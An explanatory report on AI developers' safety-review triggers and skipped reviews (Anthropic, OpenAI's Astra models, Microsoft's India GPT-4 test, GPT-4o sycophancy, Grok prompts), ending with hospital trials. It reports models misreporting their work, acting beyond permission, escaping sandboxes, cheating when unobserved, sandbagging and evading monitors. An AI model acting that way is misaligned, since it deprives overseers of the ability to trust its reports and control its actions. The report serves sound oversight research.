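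According to the Claude 4 system card, some of the evidence came from a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Those with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, scored 42%. The margins of error were wide, at 11 to 13 percentage points. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4 only its standard protections. The trigger still separated the two models, so at that stage Anthropic was not referring every model under the rule-out standard.

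The policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The launch went ahead with automated filters that block dangerous answers as the model writes them and more than 100 security controls to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic had these ready by launch day, so the decision changed the terms of the launch but may not have delayed it.

OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High for biological and chemical risk, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The Preparedness Framework didn't require the company to choose the High rating when the evidence was uncertain. OpenAI announced the rating as the company's decision and didn't say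 who had made it.

OpenAI responded to the rating by adding a two-stage monitor, in which one model picks out conversations about biology and a second checks whether an answer would be dangerous. The company had at least a month's warning, since it had outlined plans for stronger safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the threshold.

ChatGPT agent could also connect to a user's email, like the email assistant, but its biological rating did not depend on that access. A similar agent built on a model that was poor at biology would not have set off this trigger.

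### Astra, from the first alarm to release

In early August 2026, OpenAI spent a few days testing Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity. Astra showed significant advances in hacking and autonomous coding. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from the test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical ability, and it announced this the next day.

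The company then paused only those internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI also voluntarily informed the Trump administration, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Some of the slowdown had begun before the finding. Earlier the same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

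On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold because the company first wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour from smaller runs. Many other Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment work. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns.

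It is hard to tell which trigger caused the two-week halt. OpenAI's announcement gives both the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Fortune (2026) later described the halt as following the break-in, but OpenAI had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The cause matters for judging evaluation-linked triggers, because the Astra result may not have been enough to bring about the halt without the break-in.

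OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, four weeks after the first alarm. By then the company had confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first, with paying users and software developers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Because the company had never announced a release date, outsiders can't calculate how long the trigger delayed the release.

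OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's case for releasing Astra. Astra was much harder than Sol to trick into helping attackers. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. OpenAI extended its monitoring for misalignment to all outside use of Astra with tools, and introduced a "blocking" alignment evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before staff can use them.

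### The 30-minute rule

The same August announcement included a much faster trigger. OpenAI's teams are expected to pause an activity if they can't dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the flagged process as "immediately halted", which overstates the rule, because people still have to stop the process and "expected to" leaves them some discretion.

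Even so, the rule is a large improvement. OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it happened. Teams should now pause suspicious activity within about an hour of the first detection.

How often the rule interrupts harmless runs depends on how quickly staff can investigate alerts. Suppose, to use invented figures, that monitoring raises 20 top-priority alerts in a month, 19 of them false. If staff can dismiss four-fifths of the false alerts in time, they would pause about four harmless runs and the one dangerous one. If they can dismiss only half in time, they would pause nine or ten harmless runs, and researchers would start pressing them to accept weaker evidence. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of alerts or pauses so far, so outsiders can't tell how well the rule works.

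### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the *Wall Street Journal* article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed this the same day.

The evidence came from alignment tests, on which the model did worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, but neither Zeff's account nor *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) identifies who made it.

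Zeff reported that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, which makes the case hard to classify. It may have been an evaluation-linked trigger, in which a score fell below a limit that OpenAI had set in advance, or discretionary escalation, in which researchers looked at mixed results and persuaded their managers that the model wasn't ready. A company that wanted to copy OpenAI would need to know which one had worked.

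The case is still the clearest recent example of a safety concern stopping a launch, since the other models all went on sale. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI dropped it at most a few weeks before the planned launch and decided to concentrate on the safety of future models instead.

### What policy required and what leaders chose

The Preparedness Framework did not yet require OpenAI to slow down on Astra on 6 August, although Axios and Fortune both reported that it did. The requirement applies to a model that has reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI knew only that Astra might have reached it. The framework would have allowed the Safety Advisory Group to ask for more evidence first. OpenAI chose to act as if Astra had reached the threshold, and later tests confirmed that it had.

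| Decision | What the written policy required | What was left to leaders |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 | Stronger protections if Anthropic could not rule out the threshold | Judging whether the evidence ruled it out |
| High rating for ChatGPT agent | Safeguards for a model rated High | Giving that rating without definitive evidence |
| Pause on some Astra work | For a Critical model, safeguards during development and a stop until the company has specified them | Applying this while the tests were inconclusive |
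| Two-week halt in reinforcement learning | A stop for a Critical model only | Halting work on the "latest models intended for deployment", which sounds broader than Astra |
| Largest run kept on hold | No set amount of evidence about alignment | Waiting for more evidence |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled | No pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task | Cancelling the release |

The last decision has some connection with the framework, since a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra would presumably also be Critical for cybersecurity, and OpenAI could have argued that a deceptive model lacked adequate safeguards. But Jain's public explanation was that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely.

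In the Astra cases, the leaders mostly went further than the policy required. That is to their credit, but different leaders could have decided differently without breaking the policy. Much also depends on the company. In response to the same summer's events, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

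### Harm before any release review

The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was testing models, so no release review could have prevented it. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Anthropic and Meta have separately reported that models escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, during internal testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. eWeek reported that models from both companies had accessed real organisations during evaluations.

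Outside testers have had the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, which was standard practice for such tests at the time but no longer is.

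An evaluation-linked trigger can't cover this period, because it needs a test result and the danger comes from running the test. The model may also be at its most dangerous during testing, because testers remove its refusals and give it good tools to find out what a determined attacker could achieve. AISI, for example, had switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses for general release. Nobody has measured the model's abilities yet, so the people choosing precautions have to guess how capable it is. OpenAI's estimate was too low before the Hugging Face break-in.

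A company can fill the gap with a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's score. For example, it could require a security review whenever a test gives a model tools and any route to the internet. The test's owner could answer questions about both on an intake form before running anything. The company could then use the results to decide how strict the next round of tests should be.

Monitoring during internal use can also act as a trigger. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some staff access to a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. OpenAI then restored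 limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks. This worked because few people were using the model and OpenAI was monitoring it. But the company found the problem after deployment, and with a more dangerous model the first failure might have done serious damage.

### Cases that leave no record

These cases can't show how often triggers fail. Suppose the public knows of four times a company's trigger fired. If the trigger catches 80% of the cases that need review, there were about five such cases, but if it catches 20%, there were about 20 and the company missed about 16. The public would see the same four announcements either way. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception because it had a victim outside the company. If a model had behaved badly on OpenAI's own computers in a run that nobody monitored, there might have been nothing for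 anyone to report.

Companies also choose most of what they announce, and a pause followed by a successful launch reflects well on them. Outsiders can't easily identify false alarms either. Nobody has shown that Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent would have caused harm without the extra protections, and having those protections in place makes that harder to find out. In Astra's case, the company did find out, because it kept testing after the trigger fired.

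### Models that recognise tests

An evaluation-linked trigger also relies on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere, and that assumption is getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model was certain, or that it behaved better as a result. The figure also doesn't show how often the model suspects a test when it is working for real users. If it does so just as often, it can't tell the two apart, and its behaviour in tests may still be a fair guide.

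Anthropic has looked for an effect of test awareness on behaviour. Its investigators used tools that show some of what is happening inside a model, and a judge model then scored each transcript from an automated audit. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A safety committee would need to know the direction and size of the effect to decide how far to discount a good score.

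A small experiment on the related model Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one rather obvious trap. At these rates, though, adding the line would have kept Fable 5.2 out of review at a company that had set its trigger at 20%.

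The researcher also nearly missed some of the cheating. The automated grader had flagged a few attempts, but the model's descriptions of its work made the flags look like mistakes. On closer inspection, the researcher found that the model had claimed to use slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. A reviewer with half an hour to decide whether to dismiss an alert could easily accept the model's description.

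Capability tests have a similar weakness. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. In the company's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. But Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that a model so aware of being evaluated might be pretending to behave well in those tests too.

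The tests remain useful, because a model that recognises a test can still fail it. GPT-6.1 Astra did, and OpenAI cancelled its release. A bad result is therefore still good evidence of a problem, although passing is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A trigger that fires only on bad results will miss more problems as models get better at recognising tests.

Triggers that rely on monitoring avoid part of this problem because they watch the model at work, but newer models give monitors less to read. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make a model easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on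 the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written reasoning that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes.

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alert in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. In the runs the monitor missed, a rule like OpenAI's would not have helped, because the 30 minutes begin only when an alert reaches staff.

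## Reported cases of skipped or overridden review

Companies voluntarily announced most of the triggers known to have fired, but they rarely announce skipped reviews. Reports of those usually come from former employees, directors, journalists and, since Elon Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, witnesses under oath. A company's own admission is the best evidence, because the company had reason to keep quiet. Sworn testimony from a named person is good evidence of what that person saw or heard. Anonymous accounts are weaker, because readers can't judge who is speaking or what they stood to gain.

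### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board was an early attempt at a trigger based on capability. Microsoft told the UK government that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021, about two years before OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. (The AI policy database AGORA lists this statement as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, dated 26 October 2023.) The companies agreed capability thresholds that would "act as a trigger to review models" before their first release or their use in a later product. The review included finding out what the model could do.

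It is unclear where those thresholds were. In August 2024, two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan (2024), were still asking OpenAI what the threshold was and how the board made its decisions. But GPT-4 should have been an easy case, because it was more capable than anything either company had released and one of them was about to let the public use it.

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until March 2023.

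Microsoft's account of the Indian tests changed over time. In February 2023, Bing's new chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier, and Semafor reported that early testers had complained about it. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India in late 2020". That may be true, but the statement did not indicate that a newer model had arrived in 2022.

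Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that GPT-4 was involved, then admitted it. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, places the admission after the *New Yorker*'s April 2026 investigation of OpenAI, but Warren and Trahan's letter mentioned it in August 2024. Microsoft's reversal makes the basic fact about as well established as any in this area.

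OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to Madhyamam's summary of the *New Yorker* investigation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention it at a board meeting, and someone told the director Tasha McCauley informally afterwards. *The Optimist*, a 2025 book about Altman by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey, gives a similar account, in which an employee stopped a director in the hallway after a six-hour meeting. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the *New Yorker* that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the test as one of the red flags that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in November 2023.

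The accounts differ on who knew about the test in advance, so it is harder to say which step failed. In Kokotajlo's version, the safety board found out afterwards, from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. If so, nobody had registered the test, and the board had no chance to review it. In the *New Yorker*'s version, Microsoft went ahead after OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, some people at OpenAI must have known about it, although Madhyamam also reports that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership.

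The two versions call for different fixes. If nobody registered the test, the companies needed a rule that an experiment in one country counts as a deployment. If Microsoft ignored advice, they needed a way to stop a launch that lacked approval. Release software that blocked any launch without the board's approval would have worked in either case, because a team that forgot to register a test couldn't have run it.

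Microsoft also told the UK government that it had put GPT-4 through the joint review. This could also be true, because the review could have taken place after the Indian test but before the general release. An earlier review might not have found Bing's strange behaviour. In live coverage of the Musk trial, Lopatto (2026) reported that Helen Toner, another of the directors who fired Altman, said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

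### Approvals that a director asked to see

In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one.

The *New Yorker* investigation gives a similar account. Ronan Farrow, one of its writers, said in a thread that Toner asked for the documents and found no approval for the most controversial features. IBTimes UK quoted the thread in *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*.

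Hagey's account relies partly on anonymous insiders, although it concerns a named director who has publicly criticised Altman. The board's approval records would confirm or refute it, but they don't appear to be public. The board could also have approved the features later, before GPT-4's release, so the episode doesn't show that OpenAI released anything without approval.

OpenAI's best answer to the wider criticism is an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the company said the firm had found that the directors fired Altman because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This seems to conflict with the idea that the Indian test was a red flag. But both could be right, since a director who hears about a skipped review in a hallway may worry less about the product than about the chief executive's failure to mention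 it.

If the reports are accurate, the failure came after the review. The safety board had approved one feature, but the people overseeing the company heard that it had approved three. A director with access to the safety board's records can prevent this, even though a well-designed trigger can't. A spot check would probably have been enough. If Toner had asked to see the approval for one of the three features at random, she would have had a two in three chance of finding that it had none.

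### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyer's opinion

In 2023, OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-4 Turbo, a faster, cheaper version of the already approved GPT-4, needed its own safety review. TechCrunch, summarising Hagey's book, reported that Altman had said the legal department saw no need for one, but that the company's top lawyer denied having said so.

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, later gave a sworn account that appears to describe the same episode. The jury in Musk's case against OpenAI saw her video deposition in May 2026. As Peters (2026) reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, Altman told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the safety board. She then asked Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his answer and Altman's "were not the same thing".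 To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

Murati spoke to both men, so she is a good witness that their accounts differed, but a less reliable one on why. She would have found the same mismatch if Altman had taken a lawyer's loose remark about the model as a ruling.

Some of these accounts may also share a source. Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, included the episode in a 52-page memo to the directors. He testified in October 2025 that he had heard about it from Murati, had not spoken to Kwon, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. The memo therefore doesn't independently support her testimony, and Hagey's account may also rely heavily on her.

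Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. Molo was questioning an expert on nonprofit boards about facts he hoped to prove, and the expert was not there to decide whether they were true. If Murati was describing the same model, her testimony contradicts his claim and is much better evidence.

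OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk owns xAI, a rival developer, and was asking for $150 billion in damages, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. His stake in the outcome is a good reason to distrust how his lawyers describe events. Musk's interests have little bearing on the credibility of Murati, who has founded a rival company of her own but also criticised the directors for firing Altman.

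Press accounts of the trial call for caution because they differ on who was described as "creating chaos". The Standard reported that Murati accused Altman of it, while Bloomberg Government reported the phrase as a description of Musk.

By Murati's account, discretionary escalation worked. She doubted an exemption she had heard about secondhand, checked with Kwon, who had supposedly given it, and sent the model to review anyway. But this depended on her having the seniority to question the chief executive's claim and the time to check it. A company could reduce that dependence by requiring whoever grants an exemption to put it in writing and sign it. Kwon's actual opinion would then have been on file, where a more junior employee could have looked it up.

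### GPT-4o and the launch date

OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Under its first Preparedness Framework, the company had to test the model for severe risks and could release it only if the risk remaining after safeguards was no higher than "medium". OpenAI ran those tests, but the complaint is that leaders had already chosen the launch date and left the testers very little time.

The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the GPT-4o testers had about a week and that staff were invited to a launch party before the tests began. Warren and Trahan quote a former employee who called the safety work "rushed and not very solid". They also quote Jan Leike, who resigned that May as co-leader of a safety team and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was writing about the company in general, so his remark is only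 indirect evidence about the GPT-4o tests.

According to the Sun Journal, which appears to have carried the *Post*'s report, an OpenAI representative replied that he had seen in April that the timing would be tight. He and company leaders, including Murati, agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs to be ready when the final model arrived. It lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and told the Safety Advisory Group to expect results.

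The fallback plan was a good idea because a bad result should be easier to act on when reviewers can offer leaders another model to launch instead of asking them to cancel the event. The dry runs also kept testers from wasting any of their week on logistics.

But the plan helped only if the tests found something alarming within the week. The 20 business days in the later EU Code are about four times as long. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, again citing unnamed people, that testers had six months with GPT-4 and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. An ability that took as long to find in GPT-4o would have gone unnoticed until well after the launch.

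A fixed launch date also affects what happens when results are unclear. Suppose a midweek test gives an ambiguous score that would take ten days to investigate. A rule-out standard would delay the launch, but under a fixed date with a fallback for alarming results, the launch would probably go ahead because the score wouldn't trigger the fallback.

OpenAI's August 2024 system card rated the model "medium", which the framework allowed. No severe harm from the model came to light that longer testing would obviously have prevented. The best-supported conclusion is that the trigger worked and the case reached reviewers, but they had to work in conditions where they were unlikely to object.

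### A flattering update that testers doubted

GPT-4o was also involved in a clearer failure a year later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made the ChatGPT model noticeably sycophantic. It praised users' bad ideas, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Users noticed the change over the weekend, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

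Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May. At the time, the company ran automated tests on such updates, had experts talk to the model, tested for serious dangers, and then gave the update to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

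OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the problem for some time. The testers who had doubts were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. Leaders therefore had to weigh good figures against vague concerns, and they relied on the figures, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

The figures were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the update partly by whether users liked it. People tend to like flattery, at least in a short trial, so a model trained to please them would do well whether or not the change was good for them. The expert testers were the only check that didn't depend on existing tests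 or users' approval, and OpenAI discounted their evidence.

OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework ten days earlier, but it did not help because a model could flatter all its users without coming near any of the framework's capability thresholds.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when it could not measure them perfectly and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, build tests for sycophancy, and let some users try updates early and give feedback. The company said it had learned that no launch is really small. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

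The rule on blocking is the most important of these changes because it lets a concern based on someone's judgement stop a launch even when the metrics are favourable. It is still easy to ignore, since someone has to decide how much concern is enough to block a launch. A company could make the rule firmer by deciding in advance what happens when testers raise concerns. For example, if two of ten expert testers independently say that something is wrong, the launch could wait until someone has worked out what they noticed. In April 2025, this would probably have delayed the launch by a few days.

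OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the promise, but it is an easier case because the alignment tests themselves had given bad results.

### Grok's system prompt

In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Under xAI's rules, the change was supposed to go through code review, in which a colleague checks it first.

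The company said in a statement on X that the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the review. It did not name the person. The central admission is credible because the company was reporting its own failure, but outsiders have no independent evidence of how or why the person bypassed the review.

Something similar had happened in February 2025, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had made the change without asking. If he is right, xAI had known for three months before the later incident that one person could change the prompt alone.

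After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to prevent employees from modifying them without review, and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

In a much more serious failure in July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update to code "upstream" of the chatbot, made at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, had reactivated old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The instructions remained active for 16 hours. The company said the underlying language model was not to blame.

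The July incident tested only part of the May fix. xAI did not say that anyone had bypassed review this time, so it may technically have kept its promise about prompt changes. A colleague could have reviewed the update as ordinary code without noticing that it would change Grok's instructions. If so, the new check was too narrow, because it covered the file containing the prompt but not the code that decided which instructions reached the model. xAI could close that gap by having its software compare the full instructions the model is about to receive with the last set a reviewer approved, and hold the update if they differ.

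The promised constant monitoring worked badly when a chatbot posted extremist messages in public for sixteen hours. A person watching could hardly have missed them.

Publishing the prompts helped somewhat. In early July, outsiders could see that xAI had added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. But xAI traced the failure mainly to the old instructions that the code had revived, and anyone who read only the published prompt would not have seen everything the model was receiving.

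### Where each case went wrong

| Case | Step that failed | Best evidence | How outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Bing in India, 2022 | Registration, or the power to stop an unapproved launch | Microsoft's admission | A former employee and the press |
| GPT-4 features, 2022 | An accurate report of the outcome to directors | Journalists' accounts based on insiders | Reporting on Altman's firing |
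| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | The scope check, which Murati says she corrected | Murati's sworn testimony | A book and then a lawsuit |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Time for testing and review | Anonymous staff, and OpenAI's description of its fallback plan | The press |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The test, and then the decision | OpenAI's own account | Users noticed |
| Grok, May 2025 | Registration, because someone got round the review | xAI's statement | Users noticed |
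| Grok, July 2025 | Probably the scope of the new check | xAI's statement | Users noticed |

Better capability tests would have helped in few of these cases. They might have helped with GPT-4o in 2024 if the testers had also had more time. In the others, someone needed to register a launch, read a record, confirm an exemption or listen to a tester, all of which take less work than building a new evaluation.

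### Skipped reviews that stay private

Like the announced triggers, these cases are a poor guide to how often such events happen. Most became public because users saw something strange or an insider talked, so a skipped review that had no visible effect and that no insider disclosed would be missing from the table.

This can mislead outsiders about how often skipping a review leads to harm, as well as how often reviews are skipped. Suppose, using invented figures, that companies skip 100 reviews and 10 of those cases lead to visible trouble. If outsiders hear about 80% of the troublesome cases and 2% of the rest, they would know of about ten skipped reviews, eight of which went wrong. They might conclude that skipping a review usually ends badly, when it does so only one time in ten. They would also think reviews are skipped about a tenth as often as they are.

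OpenAI is involved in five of the seven cases, but this doesn't show that it skips more reviews than other companies. More of its internal decisions have probably become public, through a boardroom crisis, a book about its chief executive and a lawsuit that put its former leaders under oath. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have faced nothing quite like that, so their absence from the table is weak evidence in their favour. TechCrunch reported that at the trial, OpenAI's lawyers got a witness, Campbell, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Few people have seen the inside of both companies, so that comparison does seem speculative.

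Staff may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, according to Warren and Trahan, people who left OpenAI stood to lose all their vested equity if they criticised the company. OpenAI has since dropped those terms. It told senators that it had opened an anonymous line for concerns in March 2024. Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the directors. Those figures would be good evidence of whether staff trusted it. They also observed that OpenAI's employees seemed to air their concerns publicly only after a product was out, when it is too late for a review to change the launch.

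OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI says that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right about the reasons, but even if OpenAI's account is accurate, employees who are unsure what the rules allow may stay silent.

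Nolan (2026) concludes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since Microsoft did not choose to reveal the Indian test, nor did Altman choose to have Murati's deposition played in court. But both disclosures came years after the events, too late to affect the launches concerned.

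Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every case in which a product had bypassed the company's safety procedures. Such an account would have been more useful than any single disclosure, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one. Any company that logs its launches could compile most of this list by comparing the log with its review body's agendas and investigating each launch that appears only in the log.

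## Trials and compliance studies from hospitals and aviation

No published trial appears to have compared trigger designs at an AI developer. The closest measurements come from hospitals and airlines, where patient charts and flight recorders record what happened even if nobody raised an alarm.

### Rapid response teams and the MERIT trial

Patients on ordinary hospital wards often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop or they need intensive care. A rapid response team, which Australian hospitals call a medical emergency team, brings intensive care staff to the bedside early. Ward staff can call the team as soon as a patient's vital signs cross a set limit. *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls* (Buist, Harrison and colleagues, 2007) lists the limits at Dandenong Hospital in Melbourne, which include a pulse above 130 and more than 30 breaths a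 minute. Staff there can also call because they are "concerned", so the list combines fixed triggers with staff judgment.

The largest randomised test of these teams, MERIT, assigned 12 Australian hospitals to introduce a team and 11 to carry on as before (MERIT study investigators, 2005, *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*). The hospitals introducing a team spent four months training staff, put up posters and attached the calling criteria to every ID badge. The investigators then compared the two groups for six months.

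Staff in the hospitals with the new teams made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the others. The main outcome combined cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. But its rate barely differed, at 5.31 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.86 without, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64).

Among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team for only 30%, even though the criteria were on everyone's badge.

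MERIT doesn't show that the teams are useless. Chrysochoou and Gunn (2006), in *Demonstrating the benefit of medical emergency teams (MET) proves more difficult*, think the most likely reason for its result is that the trial lacked statistical power. The planners had calculated that 18 hospitals would be enough to detect a 30% fall in bad outcomes. But such outcomes were rarer than expected, and hospitals varied more, so the trial would have needed over 100 hospitals. Cardiac arrest teams in the comparison hospitals may also have done some of the same work.

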